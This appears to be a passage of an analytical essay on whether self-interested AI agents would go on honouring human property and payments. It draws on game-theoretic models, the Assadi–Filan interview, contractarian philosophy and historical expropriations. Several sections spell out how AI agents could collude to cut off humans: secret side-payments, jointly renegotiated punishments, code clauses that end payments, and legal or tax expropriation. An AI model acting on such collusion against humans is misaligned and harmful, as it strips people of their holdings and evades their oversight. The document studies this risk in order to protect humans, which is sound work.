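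Suppose the firm and one supplier cut out the other supplier. If the firm takes 4 or more, all three switch permanently to the arrangement where the firm keeps everything. The supplier that joined in gets at most 6 once and nothing afterwards, an average of 2 per period, which is less than the 3 it would get by keeping to the agreement. If the firm takes less than 4, the others ignore the breach, and the firm is worse off than under the agreement. This works only if everyone can see how the firm and the supplier divided the money. If they can hide that, the firm again ends up with all 10.

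The five agents are in a similar position. If they can pay one another secretly, they can secure their joint 100 no matter how patient they are, and humans get nothing. If all payments between agents are public, the rule can take any compensation into account before choosing a scapegoat. Public records of payments between agents may therefore matter as much to humans as records of payments to humans.

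The scapegoat scheme also assumes that the agents can't jointly change what they expect to happen next. Agent 1 refuses to join because it expects the others to shut it out. It would lose that reason to refuse if all five could convincingly agree to drop the punishment too. Ali and Liu let groups agree on what to do now, but not renegotiate what they expect to happen later. Human claims could survive if something prevented the agents from reaching this wider agreement.

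### What could block a joint move

An agent that proposes ending the payments risks being reported by another agent. If the proposal succeeds, the proposer gains τ in every later period. If the others shut it out for proposing this, it loses the 10 − τ it was keeping from trade. It should therefore make the proposal only if the chance of success is above 1 − τ/10, which is 10 percent if τ is 9, 50 percent if τ is 5, and 90 percent if τ is 1. Humans who claim less are safer, because the agents have less to gain by conspiring against them.

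Private information adds to the risk, since the proposer may not know which agents would join. Suppose τ = 5 and each of the other agents would either join or report the proposal, independently of the rest. The proposal is worth making only if each agent is at least 84 percent likely to join when there are four others, or at least 99.3 percent likely when there are 99. The agents would need a reason to report a proposal that would benefit them, so the rule might have to reward informers or punish silence.

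Some agents may also have their own reasons to continue the payments. One might earn fees from managing them, care about humans, or fear that the other agents would cut it off next. If the payments stopped, each of the five agents would save τ and humans would lose 5τ, so an agent would refuse to stop if it valued a unit for humans at more than a fifth of a unit for itself. But the other four could offer it the 4τ that they would save. It would then refuse only if it valued a unit for humans more than a unit for itself.

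A unanimity rule would give such an agent a veto, but the other four could leave without it. As the table shows, losing their trade with one agent would deter them only if the payment were 2.25 or less. The loyal agent would also lose all its trade by refusing to deal with them. Unanimity protects humans much better if several agents would defend it. With two loyal agents, the limit rises to 4.5.

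### Why AI agents may coordinate well

These obstacles are largest when there are many independent agents. But Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sustaining Cooperation in Populations Guided by AI* that agents that seem to act separately may take their instructions from a common model. If a hundred agents relied on just three models, a model trying to end the payments would have to persuade only two others. At τ = 5, each would have to be only 71 percent likely to join.

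AI agents may also be able to inspect one another's programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) studies players that submit programs which can read each other's code and renegotiate to make all the players better off. In the five-agent example, each program could contain a clause that ends payments to humans only if all the other programs contain the same clause. No agent would have to make a risky proposal or be the first to stop paying. Humans would be protected only if they were among the players who had to be better off, for instance because a program of their own took part.

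Readable code could also help the agents enforce the rule. They could inspect one another's programs before trading and refuse to deal with any that contained such a clause. An agent could also show that its own program would always report a proposal to stop paying, which would discourage others from making one. But this would work only if the agents couldn't hide clauses or rewrite their programs after being inspected, and if enough of them wanted to keep the rule.

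## Would taking from humans endanger everyone's property?

Because AI agents own things too, they might want to keep a rule that pays humans. In the five-agent example, all the agents could end the payments together because none of them lost anything by it. They would have something to lose if robbing humans made it more likely that somebody would later rob one of them.

The argument is that AI agents that work, invest and trade need secure property among themselves, and the rules that secure it also cover what humans own. Taking from humans would weaken those rules for everyone, so each agent would do better to leave humans alone, even if they contribute nothing and can't fight back.

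### How the argument developed

In 2009, Robin Hanson compared choosing what future robots should be like with choosing a country to live in. People who want to retire abroad have no skills to sell, so they look for low prices, people they like and safety from theft. They don't much mind whether the locals share their values. Hanson thought humans would be in the same position once robots were vastly more capable, and that a law both sides accepted would matter more than shared values.

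Hanson gave more specific advice in *Seek Peace, Not Values*. Trade, contracts and treaties already keep the peace between strangers with very different values. He recommended that humans and robots live intermingled, so that alliances would include both, and that robots use the same institutions among themselves as they use with humans.

In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) imagined an economy run by emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains. Humans would live on their investments in this economy, and he hoped the emulations would leave them in peace because "we rarely kill our retirees and take their stuff". Older emulations would retire too, and since wars and revolutions would threaten them as well as humans, they would be humans' allies in keeping society stable.

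The retirement comparison explains what humans should want but not why robots would provide it. People who retire abroad rely on a state that already protects foreigners' property for its own reasons.

Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, at first doubted that law could protect humans from far more powerful AI, because one AI facing one person would benefit from theft as soon as it could gain more from using the property than it would lose by stealing it. She came to think this reasoning doesn't carry over to a large group. She described law as a commitment by most of the group to side with whoever is being dominated, and gave two reasons why self-interested agents might keep it. First, anyone recruiting a majority to abandon the commitment risks being reported, as in the earlier example of agents plotting to end the payments. Second, if the plot succeeds, its members are left in a smaller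 group that has a record of robbing minorities. Everyone then expects the others to join the next robbery, which makes it easier to organise.

Guive Assadi turned this into a proposal in *The case for AI property rights*. He is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers. He would give AI systems with lasting goals the right to earn wages, make contracts and own property while they still work alongside humans. They would then have something to lose if property became insecure. Unlike Salib and Goldstein, who rely on continuing trade in human labour, he allows for humans who do no work and live entirely on what they own.

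Assadi calls secure property a focal point, meaning an arrangement that people keep to because they expect others to. A robbery matters if it changes what AI agents expect of one another, even if it makes none of them stronger or weaker. Even an AI that wants only paperclips might prefer to work, invest and buy them if it could lose everything in a failed revolution.

### What the fear is worth

Suppose that taking human property brings each agent a one-off gain E. It also adds a chance q per period that the agent will later lose L when somebody takes its property. (L now stands for a loss instead of the delay before humans notice a breach.) The agent expects to lose an extra qL in every later period, so restraint pays if

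E < δqL / (1 − δ).

With δ = 0.95, q = 0.01 and L = 100, the threshold is 19. It falls to 1.9 if q is 0.001 and to zero if q is 0. The formula allows an agent to lose 100 more than once. If the loss could happen only once, the first threshold would be about 16.

The variable q measures only the risk that a robbery adds. If an agent already faces a 3 percent chance of losing its property each period and would face 4 percent after a robbery, q is 0.01. If the chance is 4 percent either way, q is zero and the agent has no reason to hold back.

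The same calculation applies to a regular payment. An agent that permanently stops paying τ per period gains τ/(1 − δ) in present value, so the fear of setting a precedent can protect a payment of up to δqL. With these numbers, that is 0.95 per agent, or 4.75 in total from the five agents to humans. The threat of exclusion from trade could support ten times as much, but it disappears if all five agents stop paying together. The fear of a precedent remains even when they decide jointly, because each agent still has to coexist with the others.

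The danger to humans also depends on how much they own. If every AI agent has 100 and the agents would divide human property equally, each would gain less than 19 as long as humans own less than 19 percent as much as the agents do. Humans who own a small share of the economy are therefore safer than humans who own half of it. But if q is 0.001, even owning 2 percent as much as the agents do is too much to be safe.

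An agent is more tempted to steal alone, because it keeps everything it takes and bears only its own share of the later risk. Suppose a thousand agents could divide human property worth 10,000. Each would gain 10 but lose 19 in today's terms from the later risk, so they would leave the property alone. But any one of them would gain by stealing 20 for itself if nobody stopped it. The other 999 would each lose 19 and gain nothing from that theft, so they would have a reason to stop the thief. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview, Assadi suggests that AI systems might police one another in this way.

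Some thefts might still happen. Filan, who conducted the interview, supposes that each AI has a 0.5 percent chance of taking human property even though it isn't quite rational to do so, which would mean a 39 percent chance that at least one in a hundred AIs does. Others would then have less reason to hold back, which Assadi calls "somewhat concerning". Agents also have less reason to hold back beforehand if they expect a theft. If there is a 10 percent chance each period that somebody else will set the precedent anyway, an agent that holds back only delays the danger, and the threshold of 19 falls to 5.9.

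Assadi argues that even if the most capable agents didn't fear for their own property, they would still have to deal with others who did. In an example from the interview, the strongest AIs do 60 percent of all work and weaker ones do the other 40 percent. After seeing humans robbed, the weaker AIs might refuse to work for the same wages. With the numbers above, each would want about 1 more per period to make up for the added risk, and the strong AIs would pay it.

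Filan replies that the strong AIs could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs might wreck the computers first. Small models might also remain the cheapest way to do simple, repetitive work, so the strong AIs would have to replace any they destroyed. Both answers rely on the weaker AIs being useful or able to do damage. Humans who are neither are protected only if the weaker AIs see an attack on humans as a threat to themselves.

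### A line between humans and AI agents

Grace pointed out the main weakness of her own argument. If one clear line divides society, people on the stronger side can expect everyone else on that side to join in robbing the weaker side, which makes the robbery easier to organise. They also have less reason to fear a repeat, because no other line is as obvious and the robbery can pass as a special case.

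This could reduce q almost to zero. Suppose a general breakdown of property would give an agent a 5 percent chance per period of losing its 100. If agents think there is a one in five chance that robbing humans would cause such a breakdown, q is 0.01 and the threshold is 19, as before. If they think the chance is one in a thousand, q is 0.00005 and the threshold is about 0.1.

The distinction between humans and AI agents is very clear. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the website of a book that warns against building superhuman AI, compares human owners to hens. Nobody who sees a farmer take eggs from his own hen concludes that he will steal from his neighbours. AI agents could likewise respect one another's property and ignore human property without inconsistency. *on owning galaxies* makes the same objection, that AI agents might recognise one another's property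 under an agreement that excludes humans.

Filan points out that people don't stop eating pigs for fear that more powerful AI systems will follow their example. Assadi replies that pigs don't respect anyone's life or property, so eating them breaks no shared rule. He adds that most people have never considered that AI might one day rule them, whereas AI agents will know that more capable successors are coming. But Filan notes that most people who work on AI risk aren't vegetarian. Knowing that they might set a precedent evidently doesn't change people's behaviour much if they don't believe that anyone will follow it.

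The reply about shared rules is stronger, and it explains why Assadi wants AI systems to join the human property system early. He compares Amazon with a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man couldn't understand Amazon's contracts or software, but Amazon doesn't take his stall. This shows that one set of rules can cover very unequal owners, but not that the strongest owner would keep the rules voluntarily, since a state stronger than Amazon protects the ice cream seller.

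Grace proposed making the distinction between humans and robots less sharp. She thought humans would be safer among many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, with friendships and trade between them, and that separate laws for each group would be a terrible mistake. Joint ownership might also help, because if humans and AI agents held shares in the same funds, an agent couldn't seize a whole fund without robbing other agents. But if the register showed who owned each share, the agent could still cancel only the human ones.

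### Three cases where the argument fails

Assadi accepts that agents might do better under some other arrangement than existing property law, and he considers three possibilities.

In the first, a single AI rapidly surpasses everyone else. No other agent can then learn from a robbery or retaliate for it, so q is zero. Assadi puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own software, at 5 to 10 percent. He thinks such an explosion would be difficult with a fixed supply of chips and no new data from the outside world. In the interview he also puts the risk of human extinction or slavery at roughly 5 to 10 percent if AI systems get property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These are personal estimates, and he attributes much of the remaining risk to a single AI, or a well-coordinated society of AIs, that no longer needs the rest of the economy.

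The second possibility is that AI agents coordinate so well that they don't need property rules to avoid conflict. Assadi doubts this because even rational parties can fail to agree when they hide information or can't commit to keeping a promise. Sharing code may prove little, because neural networks are hard to understand even from the inside. The agents might jointly build another AI to enforce their treaties, but one of them could plant a hidden weakness in it. These are good reasons to expect disputes among AI agents. But the agents could still rob humans without settling all their disputes, as long as they agreed not to respect human property.

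The third possibility is that AI systems respect each other's property but not humans'. Assadi answers that most natural divisions in the world don't lead to war. He thinks wars of extermination usually come from irrational ideology or from having to carry out a threat meant as a deterrent. He also thinks that denying AI systems rights would make the division between them and humans more dangerous, and he points to the massacres that followed some slave revolts. But his evidence about war doesn't address the main worry, which is that humans who couldn't resist might lose their property without any war.

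### Taking within the rules

AI agents might also acquire human property without openly breaking any rule. *On owning galaxies* suggests that an advanced AI could find a legally binding way to get people to sign everything away. Other agents would then see valid contracts instead of thefts. They might still worry about being tricked themselves, but agents good at reading contracts would worry less.

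AI agents could also take human property by taxing land and shares whose owners do no work. *dos capital* notes that heavy taxation of wealth is already a way of not respecting private property, though a relatively nice one. A tax that took a tenth of human property each period would leave humans with 12 percent after twenty periods. Working agents would be exempt, so they would have little to fear until they stopped working.

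Assadi mainly tries to rule out total expropriation. He describes Thomas Jefferson's plan to acquire most of Native nations' land, partly by coercion, as economically rational though not necessarily just. On that view, the agents could take most of what humans own without acting against their own interest, as long as they left something.

### When governments took from one group

A government that robs one group can lose in two ways. It loses what the victims would have produced, and it may frighten other people into working, lending or investing less. Only the second cost would protect humans who produced nothing. (Victims may also fight back, but that depends on their power to impose costs.)

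Assadi's main example of the damage is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned grain between 1918 and 1921. In the interview he says industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery* (Markevich and Harrison, 2011) supports part of his case, finding that Russia's economy held up better in the First World War than historians had thought and did correspondingly worse in the Civil War. But the fighting and the seizures happened together, so the totals don't show how much damage each did. The Bolsheviks also took from the people who grew the food and ran the factories. Peasants planted less because they expected to lose their own grain, which is weak evidence of what would happen if a government took only from people who produce nothing.

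His Alaska example does concern a distinct group. He puts the state's wealth, excluding federal property, at about $1 trillion and asks why the other 49 states don't change the constitution and take it. His main answer is that everyone else would fear being next. Filan replies that Alaskans would put up a fight, and that other Americans see Alaskans as people like themselves. Nobody has tried it, so we can't learn from the example which reason matters most. There is evidence against his main answer from 1942, when the US government removed about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, most of them citizens. Many had to sell or abandon farms and shops for far less than they were worth. Americans of other backgrounds showed little sign of fearing for their own property, perhaps because the government had chosen whom to remove by ancestry.

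Assadi cites the expropriation of the Cherokee as an example of one that harmed the people who carried it out. He says that Jefferson's policy of encouraging Native nations to take up modern farming was working until Andrew Jackson broke the government's promises in the 1830s. Other Native nations then had less reason to trust the United States, which worsened later wars.

Historians see more continuity between the two presidents. In 1802, Jefferson's administration promised Georgia that it would end Native land titles within the state. The next year, Jefferson wrote that he would be glad to see influential Native leaders fall into debt, because they would then sell land to pay it off. In *Jefferson and the Indians* (1999), Anthony Wallace traces the later removals partly to Jefferson's policies.

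Much of the harm that the removals did to the United States came from Native resistance. About 1,500 American soldiers died in a war with the Seminoles that began in 1835. Distrust probably made later negotiations harder, although nations further west continued to sign treaties with the United States, often under pressure, until Congress ended the practice in 1871. Northern financiers, by contrast, put money into the land that Native people were losing, as Claudio Saunt describes in *Unworthy Republic* (2020). They evidently didn't expect the government to take their own property next.

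Assadi regards the colonisation of Tasmania as the most plausible case of a clearly rational total expropriation. He argues that it differs from the AI case because the gap in capability was enormous and because the two groups didn't start out in the same property system. In his account, the British couldn't negotiate with the Aboriginal Tasmanians because they had no authorities to negotiate with. Henry Reynolds argues in *Fate of a Free People* (1995) that the Aboriginal Tasmanians did end the fighting through a negotiated agreement, which the British then failed to honour. If Reynolds is right, being able to negotiate didn't protect them.

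### Selective protection in Mexico and Germany

Governments can also protect some owners while robbing others. In *The Politics of Property Rights*, Haber, Razo and Maurer (2003) asked why much of Mexico's economy kept growing through revolution and political violence. During the revolution the government seized the banks' reserves, but oil production rose to a peak in 1921, and manufacturing recovered quickly.

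Their explanation is that investors only need to believe the government will respect their own property. Some owners in Mexico got this assurance by sharing their profits with a third party that could hurt the government if it broke its promise, such as a powerful politician, a general or a labour union. Oil companies could also call on the United States. Mexico still expropriated the foreign oil companies in 1938, but while the protection lasted, it let owners invest even though the government had robbed others. This is a serious problem for the claim that the same rules protect everyone.

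*Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindemann and Waldinger, 2021) studies large firms in Nazi Germany that lost senior Jewish managers after 1933. These firms' share prices, dividends and returns on assets fell relative to those of other firms and stayed lower for years. The paper estimates the total loss of market value at about 1.8 percent of Germany's national product. Firms suffered more when the managers they lost were highly educated or had many connections to other companies.

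That loss came from the managers' skills and contacts. A comparison between firms can't measure a fear that affected all of them equally, so we need other evidence on whether non-Jewish owners felt threatened. Buchheim and Scherner (2006), in *The Role of Private Property in the Nazi Economy*, found that industrial firms kept considerable freedom over production and investment. Even for war projects, the state usually offered them a choice of contracts instead of forcing them to take part. Peter Hayes objects that the regime's readiness to use force limited this freedom. In 1933, for example, it made the aircraft manufacturer Hugo Junkers, who wasn't Jewish, give up control of his company. But this happened before the state took most Jewish businesses, so it is poor evidence that those seizures led the state to take from other owners.

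Assadi cites the pastor Martin Niemöller, who supported Hitler at first but turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. Niemöller learned that persecution could spread further than he had expected, but most German business owners seem to have concluded that it wouldn't spread to them.

### When other people did take fright

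Zimbabwe is better evidence for Assadi. From 2000 the government seized most of the country's large white-owned farms. Craig Richardson argued in 2005 that the damage went far beyond farming, because banks had lent against the land and investors no longer trusted property titles. Ian Scoones and colleagues, in *Zimbabwe's Land Reform* (2010), found that many of the new smallholders invested and did better than critics claimed. The country also had other serious problems, including hyperinflation, so fear of losing property can't explain the whole economic collapse.

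| Who lost property or positions | Cost of losing the victims' work, or of their resistance | Cost of fear among others |
|---|---|---|
| Most producers in Russia, 1918–21 | Very large | Hard to separate, since nearly everyone was a target |
| The Cherokee and other Native nations, 1830s | War with the Seminoles | Distrust among other Native nations, but little among investors |
| Jewish managers in Germany, from 1933 | About 1.8 percent of national product | Little sign of it, though historians disagree |
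| White farmers in Zimbabwe, from 2000 | A fall in commercial farming | Less lending and investment, though other causes contributed |

The banks in Zimbabwe had a direct reason to object, since they lost their collateral when the farmers lost their land. Humans could give AI agents a similar reason by borrowing from them against human property. An agent that had lent 50 against a human's land would lose if another agent seized the land without repaying the loan. But agents planning a joint robbery could agree to repay the lenders first and divide only the rest of the land's value.

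Recent sanctions show how the fear of losing property can spread to some owners and not others. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves. Central banks have since bought gold, which is harder to freeze when stored at home, at roughly twice their earlier pace. Arslanalp, Eichengreen and Simpson-Bell (2023), in *Gold as International Reserves*, found that countries tended to hold more of their reserves in gold when they faced financial sanctions. Close allies of the United States had much less reason to worry. An AI agent that saw humans lose their property would likewise consider whether it might one day be in the same position.

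## Paying those who cannot contribute because one may join them

An AI agent that earns its living today may be unable to do so once someone builds a better agent. If it expects that, it has a reason to favour a rule under which those who can work support those who can't, and the same rule might protect humans. Philosophers have long argued about a human version of this idea, which concerns people too ill or disabled to contribute to their society.

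### Justice for those with nothing to offer

One old theory holds that justice is a set of rules that people follow because everyone who follows them gains. Eriksson's (2024) essay *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* ("Justice as mutual advantage") illustrates it with people who grow tomatoes. If someone who took no part asks for a few, the growers may generously give them some, but on this view they don't owe any.

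In 1751, David Hume imagined rational creatures living among us who were too weak in body and mind ever to resist us or make us suffer for mistreating them. He thought humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us "in so unequal a confederacy", and they could not own property. He added that Europeans had been tempted to see the native peoples of the Americas in this way, and had often abandoned justice and even humanity in dealing with them.

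In *Contractarianism and cooperation*, Stark (2009) sets out the reasoning that people accept limits on what they may do to others in return for limits on what others may do to them. On this reasoning, someone who could exploit or exclude everyone else would give something up by accepting such limits and get nothing back.

David Gauthier, who based morality on rational bargaining in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), accepted that such a morality excludes those who cannot contribute. He wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe disabilities from birth "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". He asked what weight a reader's offended intuitions could have if morality has to fit within rational choice. Critics reply that a theory which gives vulnerable people nothing because they are vulnerable isn't a theory of justice. Philosophers call this the vulnerability objection.

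John Rawls rejected bargaining as a basis for justice. In Stark's example, Mary and Marty receive $100 only if they agree how to divide it. Mary hardly cares, so she can hold out for $75, and Marty, who is desperate, accepts $25. Rawls held that such a division is not just, because it reflects Mary's bargaining strength. He asked instead which rules people would choose if they didn't know their own talents or social position. But this is a thought experiment, and an AI agent that knows how capable it is would need a reason to set that knowledge aside.

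### The Provider-Recipient game

*Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (Vanderschraaf, 2011) argues that the objection depends on an extra assumption, the Contribution Requirement, that only those who contribute to the joint surplus may share in it. Vanderschraaf offers a game in which self-interested people do without that requirement, and developed the theory in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019).

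The game has no fixed last period. Each period, it pairs people at random and gives them roles. *Sharing with the vulnerable?* (Eriksson, 2022) describes these roles as follows.

- **A provider** produces a good and decides how much of it to offer their partner.
- **An active recipient** can accept the offer or reject it. Rejecting it destroys the whole good.
- **An inactive recipient** can do nothing, so the provider keeps as much as they like.

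An active recipient can insist on a share by threatening to destroy the good. A provider who thought only about today would give nothing to an inactive recipient, who has no such power to harm the provider.

A record of past behaviour protects the inactive. Everyone starts out innocent and becomes guilty by offering an innocent partner less than half of the good. Providers offer half to innocent partners and nothing to guilty ones. Active recipients accept offers from innocent providers and reject any offer from a guilty one, however generous.

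Suppose the good is 2 units and a person's benefit is the square root of what they get. Half the good is then worth 1 and all of it is worth 1.41, so the second unit adds less than the first. The table compares two rules for a person who is equally likely to be in each of four situations.

| Situation in this period | Benefit if providers share with everyone | Benefit if providers share only with active recipients |
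|---|---|---|
| Provider with an active partner | 1 | 1 |
| Provider with an inactive partner | 1 | 1.41 |
| Active recipient | 1 | 1 |
| Inactive recipient | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 0.85 |

Sharing with everyone works as insurance. It moves units from periods when a person would have 2 to periods when they would have none, without increasing the total. If the second unit were worth as much as the first, the average value would be 1 with or without sharing, and the insurance would bring no benefit.

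A provider who keeps both units from an inactive partner gains 0.41 once and becomes guilty. From then on they get nothing as a recipient, and active partners destroy whatever they produce. They do well only when they are the provider and their partner is inactive, so their average falls from 1 to 0.35. At δ = 0.9, losing 0.65 in every later period is equivalent to losing 5.8 today, so sharing is better for them.

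An active recipient who punishes a guilty provider by rejecting a generous offer gives up a benefit, and in Eriksson's summary, accepting the offer wouldn't make the recipient guilty. This weakens the punishment, because the threat to reject is believable only if accepting also carries some penalty.

Someone who is inactive all their life never provides anything, but they also never make a mean offer, so they keep the label "innocent" and receive 1 whenever their partner is a provider.

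### What the 0.2929 threshold measures

People differ in how often they are inactive and in how often they have to share with an inactive partner. Vanderschraaf considered a person whose partner is inactive every time that person is the provider, which makes sharing as burdensome as it can be. According to Eriksson, this person is still better off under a rule of sharing with everyone than under a rule of sharing only with active recipients if they are inactive themselves more than 29.29% of the time.

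Eriksson reports the 29.29 percent threshold without deriving it, but it follows from the square-root benefit used above if the person is a provider the rest of the time. Sharing then lowers their benefit by 0.4142 in each period as a provider and raises it by 1 in each inactive period. At the threshold they are a provider 70.71 percent of the time, so their average loss per period is 0.7071 × 0.4142 = 0.2929, which equals their average gain.

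The threshold is therefore how often contributors must expect to be helpless themselves before they gain from helping others who are. It does not limit how inactive the recipients may be.

### Why contributors might still leave some people out

Eriksson accepts that the game shows sharing can be in contributors' interest, but she doubts that self-interested contributors would choose this rule. They could do better by sharing with everyone except people who are permanently inactive and easy to identify. For example, if a contributor is the provider in half of all periods, and the partner is permanently inactive in a tenth of those, excluding such partners brings the contributor an extra 0.41 in one period out of twenty, or about 0.02 a period. The gain is small, but a contributor who will never be permanently inactive gives up nothing to get it. Punishments could enforce either rule, so they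 don't explain why anyone would choose the more generous one.

Van Schoelandt (2022), in *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage*, notes that hardly any society holds that people lose their claims to justice each night when they fall asleep. Everyone sleeps, so everyone gains from a rule that protects sleepers. This reason does not extend to people who have been unable to work since birth, because no one who can work today will become one of them.

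Eriksson also considers whether the people left out might contribute. Redesigned workplaces or training could let some of them work, but self-interested contributors would pay for these only if the extra work was worth more to them than it cost. Everyone can contribute by refraining from crime, but nobody would pay for that restraint unless the person could otherwise do real damage. The first case depends on the joint surplus s and the second on the power to impose costs d, so neither gives contributors a reason to support someone for whom both are zero.

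She concludes that dropping the Contribution Requirement brings in a moral assumption from outside the theory. Vanderschraaf had made a similar complaint about Gauthier, whose bargainers respect one another's property before they have agreed on anything.

Eriksson finds it more promising to treat the theory as an explanation of why people share. In the distant past, telling the permanently helpless from the temporarily ill may have taken more attention than it was worth, so people may have evolved a tendency to share with both. That explanation gives humans little reason to expect AI agents to share with them, because AI agents could probably tell a human from an AI agent with almost no effort.

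Von Platz (2022), in *The silver bullet*, objects that the game doesn't match the problem. The game shows that mutual advantage can protect the vulnerable in some situations, but the objection to mutual advantage is that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations. Van Schoelandt agrees that mutual advantage can't guarantee protection, but he argues that a guarantee is too much to demand of a conception of justice. He thinks it is more fruitful to ask how likely protection is and which conditions make it more likely. Humans would need to know the same about AI agents, because the mere possibility of an income wouldn't be enough to live on.

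Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, denies that the arrangement is mutually advantageous. His model is based on British workers who took up a collection whenever one of them was too sick to work. A worker who fails to contribute loses good standing, and with it the right to receive help, until they next contribute. If the group gives permanent good standing to a few people who can never contribute, the others still do best by following the rule. But two self-interested farmers who agree to help with each other's harvest wouldn't make the same agreement with someone who could never help.

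Sugden suggests that sympathy could extend the rule to people who cannot contribute. Once workers believe that everyone who isn't sick should contribute, it is a small step to add "if they can", and they would think it inhumane to turn away someone who can't. He reads Hume as holding that duties of humanity can be as strict as duties of justice. In Hume's time, the law required every British parish to support its destitute inhabitants, and local property taxes paid for this support.

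On this account, sympathy may be needed only to start the rule, and self-interest can sustain it. AI agents that began with some care for humans could adopt a rule that covered humans. Even if that care later faded, each agent would lose by breaking the rule alone. All the agents could still drop the rule together, as in the five-agent example.

Vanderschraaf worries that, without the Contribution Requirement, the rules of mutual advantage might cover too many beings, including embryos and some animals. In *Strategic Justice* he argues that a community would probably limit its membership to humans because that boundary is easy to recognise. AI agents could limit their own community to AI agents for the same reason.

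### The pension game

In Vanderschraaf's game, most people move in and out of usefulness. An AI agent that falls behind its successors is unlikely to catch up, so its position is more like old age than illness. Economists model this case with a simple pension game, which goes back to a 1958 paper by Paul Samuelson. Hammond (1975), in *Charity*, asked whether giving is altruism or a form of cooperative egoism, and the pension game shows how it could be the latter.

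Each generation lives for two periods. It has 2 units of goods when young and nothing when old, and the goods spoil, so nobody can save. The old can't repay the young, because they will be dead by the next period. Only the next generation can reward the young for helping the old.

The rule is that the young give 1 to the old if the old gave 1 to their own elders. With the square-root benefit, a young person who pays has 1 unit in each period, which is worth 1 + δ. One who refuses has 2 units and then nothing, which is worth √2, or about 1.41. Paying is at least as good if

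1 + δ ≥ √2,

so the weight on old age has to be at least about 0.41.

This is the same condition as the 0.2929 threshold. In both games, giving lowers a player's payoff by 0.41 and receiving raises it by 1, so the times of need must count for at least 0.41 times as much as the times of plenty. Someone who is inactive 29.29 percent of the time and a provider 70.71 percent is exactly at this minimum, since 29.29 divided by 70.71 is about 0.41.

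Taken literally, the rule would also punish those who enforce it. If one generation fails to pay, the next is supposed to refuse it a pension, but the generation that refuses would then have paid nobody and would lose its own pension. It would do better to pay the defaulter, so the threat would not be credible. The rule must therefore excuse a generation that refuses to pay a defaulter. Vanderschraaf's game does this by labelling players innocent or guilty, and a player becomes guilty only by making a stingy offer to an innocent partner.

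The agreement also depends on each AI agent valuing a second unit less than the first. An agent that valued every unit equally would be giving up 1 now for 1 later, which is never worthwhile if δ is below 1. Growth could make up for this, because if each generation is larger than the last and all its members contribute, each old agent receives more than it gave. At δ = 0.95, growth of 5.3 percent per generation is enough.

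The first old generation receives a pension without having paid for one. Real pension schemes often start similarly. Ida May Fuller, who in 1940 became the first American to receive a monthly Social Security pension, had paid $24.75 in contributions. She lived to be 100 and collected more than $22,000.

### Humans as the first pensioners

Humans could be the first old generation in a scheme run by AI agents. Nobody seems to have used either game to argue this in print. Hanson comes close when he expects older emulations to retire and side with humans, and so does Assadi when he points out that AI agents will know more capable successors are coming. The rest of the argument is inferred from the models and depends on what AI agents expect and want.

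AI agents would have reason to join such a scheme only if they expected better AI agents to supersede them. If p is the chance that no later generation will come to support the present one, the young pay only if δ(1 − p) ≥ 0.41. At δ = 0.9, p can be as high as 0.54. But if everyone knew which generation would be the last, the scheme would unravel, like the ten-year agreement with a known last date.

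AI agents would also have to care what happened to them after they were replaced. An agent built to cure a disease might be content to let a better researcher take over and to have its owner switch it off. An agent that helped design its successor could try to give it goals that included looking after its predecessor. If that worked, the agent wouldn't need a general rule that supports those who can no longer contribute, and humans would have no such rule to benefit from.

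Unlike the people in the pension game, AI agents might be able to save by accumulating chips or shares. They would then need their successors only to leave those savings alone. A rule against taking from anyone who has been superseded would also suit humans who live on what they own.

The hardest condition to meet is that later AI agents put humans in the same class as superseded AI agents. The first AI generation would be better off if later agents didn't, as the table shows for δ = 0.9.

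| What happens | Units when young | Units when old | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| It pays humans, and its successors pay it | 1 | 1 | 1.90 |
| It pays humans nothing, and its successors pay it anyway | 2 | 1 | 2.31 |
| Nobody pays anyone | 2 | 0 | 1.41 |

The first AI generation would therefore prefer to be the first to receive pensions. Eriksson's exclusion argument applies here too, with humans as the group that contributors can identify and leave out.

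Whether the first generation would take that risk depends on its successors. Let r be the chance that its successors will treat a failure to pay humans as a breach and refuse to support it. Paying humans 1 costs the first generation 0.41 and protects a pension worth δ, so the first generation will pay if δr is at least 0.41. At δ = 0.9, r must be at least 46 percent. A smaller claim is much safer. If humans receive 0.1 instead of 1, the cost falls to 0.036, and r needs to be only about 4 percent.

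The successors would have a motive to declare the first generation in breach, because they could then keep both their units and still get a pension if the next generation accepted the excuse. But that generation could also keep both its units by rejecting the excuse and treating the successors as the defaulters. Whether neglecting humans counts as a breach therefore depends on what each generation expects the next one to think, because self-interest doesn't settle it. The clear line between humans and AI agents makes it easy to think that humans don't count.

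Humans do have one advantage over the people Eriksson is worried about, who have never been able to work. Contributors can safely exclude those people because no contributor will ever become one of them. But AI agents that excluded everyone who was permanently inactive would be excluding their own future selves, so they might prefer to support anyone who contributed while able to. That rule would cover humans who worked before AI agents replaced them, but not people born later, unless the agents treated humanity as a single claimant.

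Families offer another model for such a rule. *The Political Economy of Intergenerational Cooperation* examines self-enforcing family constitutions, which govern decisions to have children and transfers between generations. If AI agents had a rule that each generation supports the one that built it, humans would qualify because they built the first generation. That past work gives a self-interested agent no reason to pay them, but it might make them an obvious group to include.

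Unlike the first old generation, humans wouldn't disappear after one period, so every AI generation would have to support them, along with any earlier AI agents still running. If humans as a group and each retired AI generation claimed 0.1, and output stayed at 2, the twentieth generation would owe everything it produced. If output doubled with each generation, the tenth would produce 1,024 and owe only 1. The scheme is therefore much easier to sustain in a growing economy, though land is again an exception.

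## Keeping an agreement with nothing to gain from it

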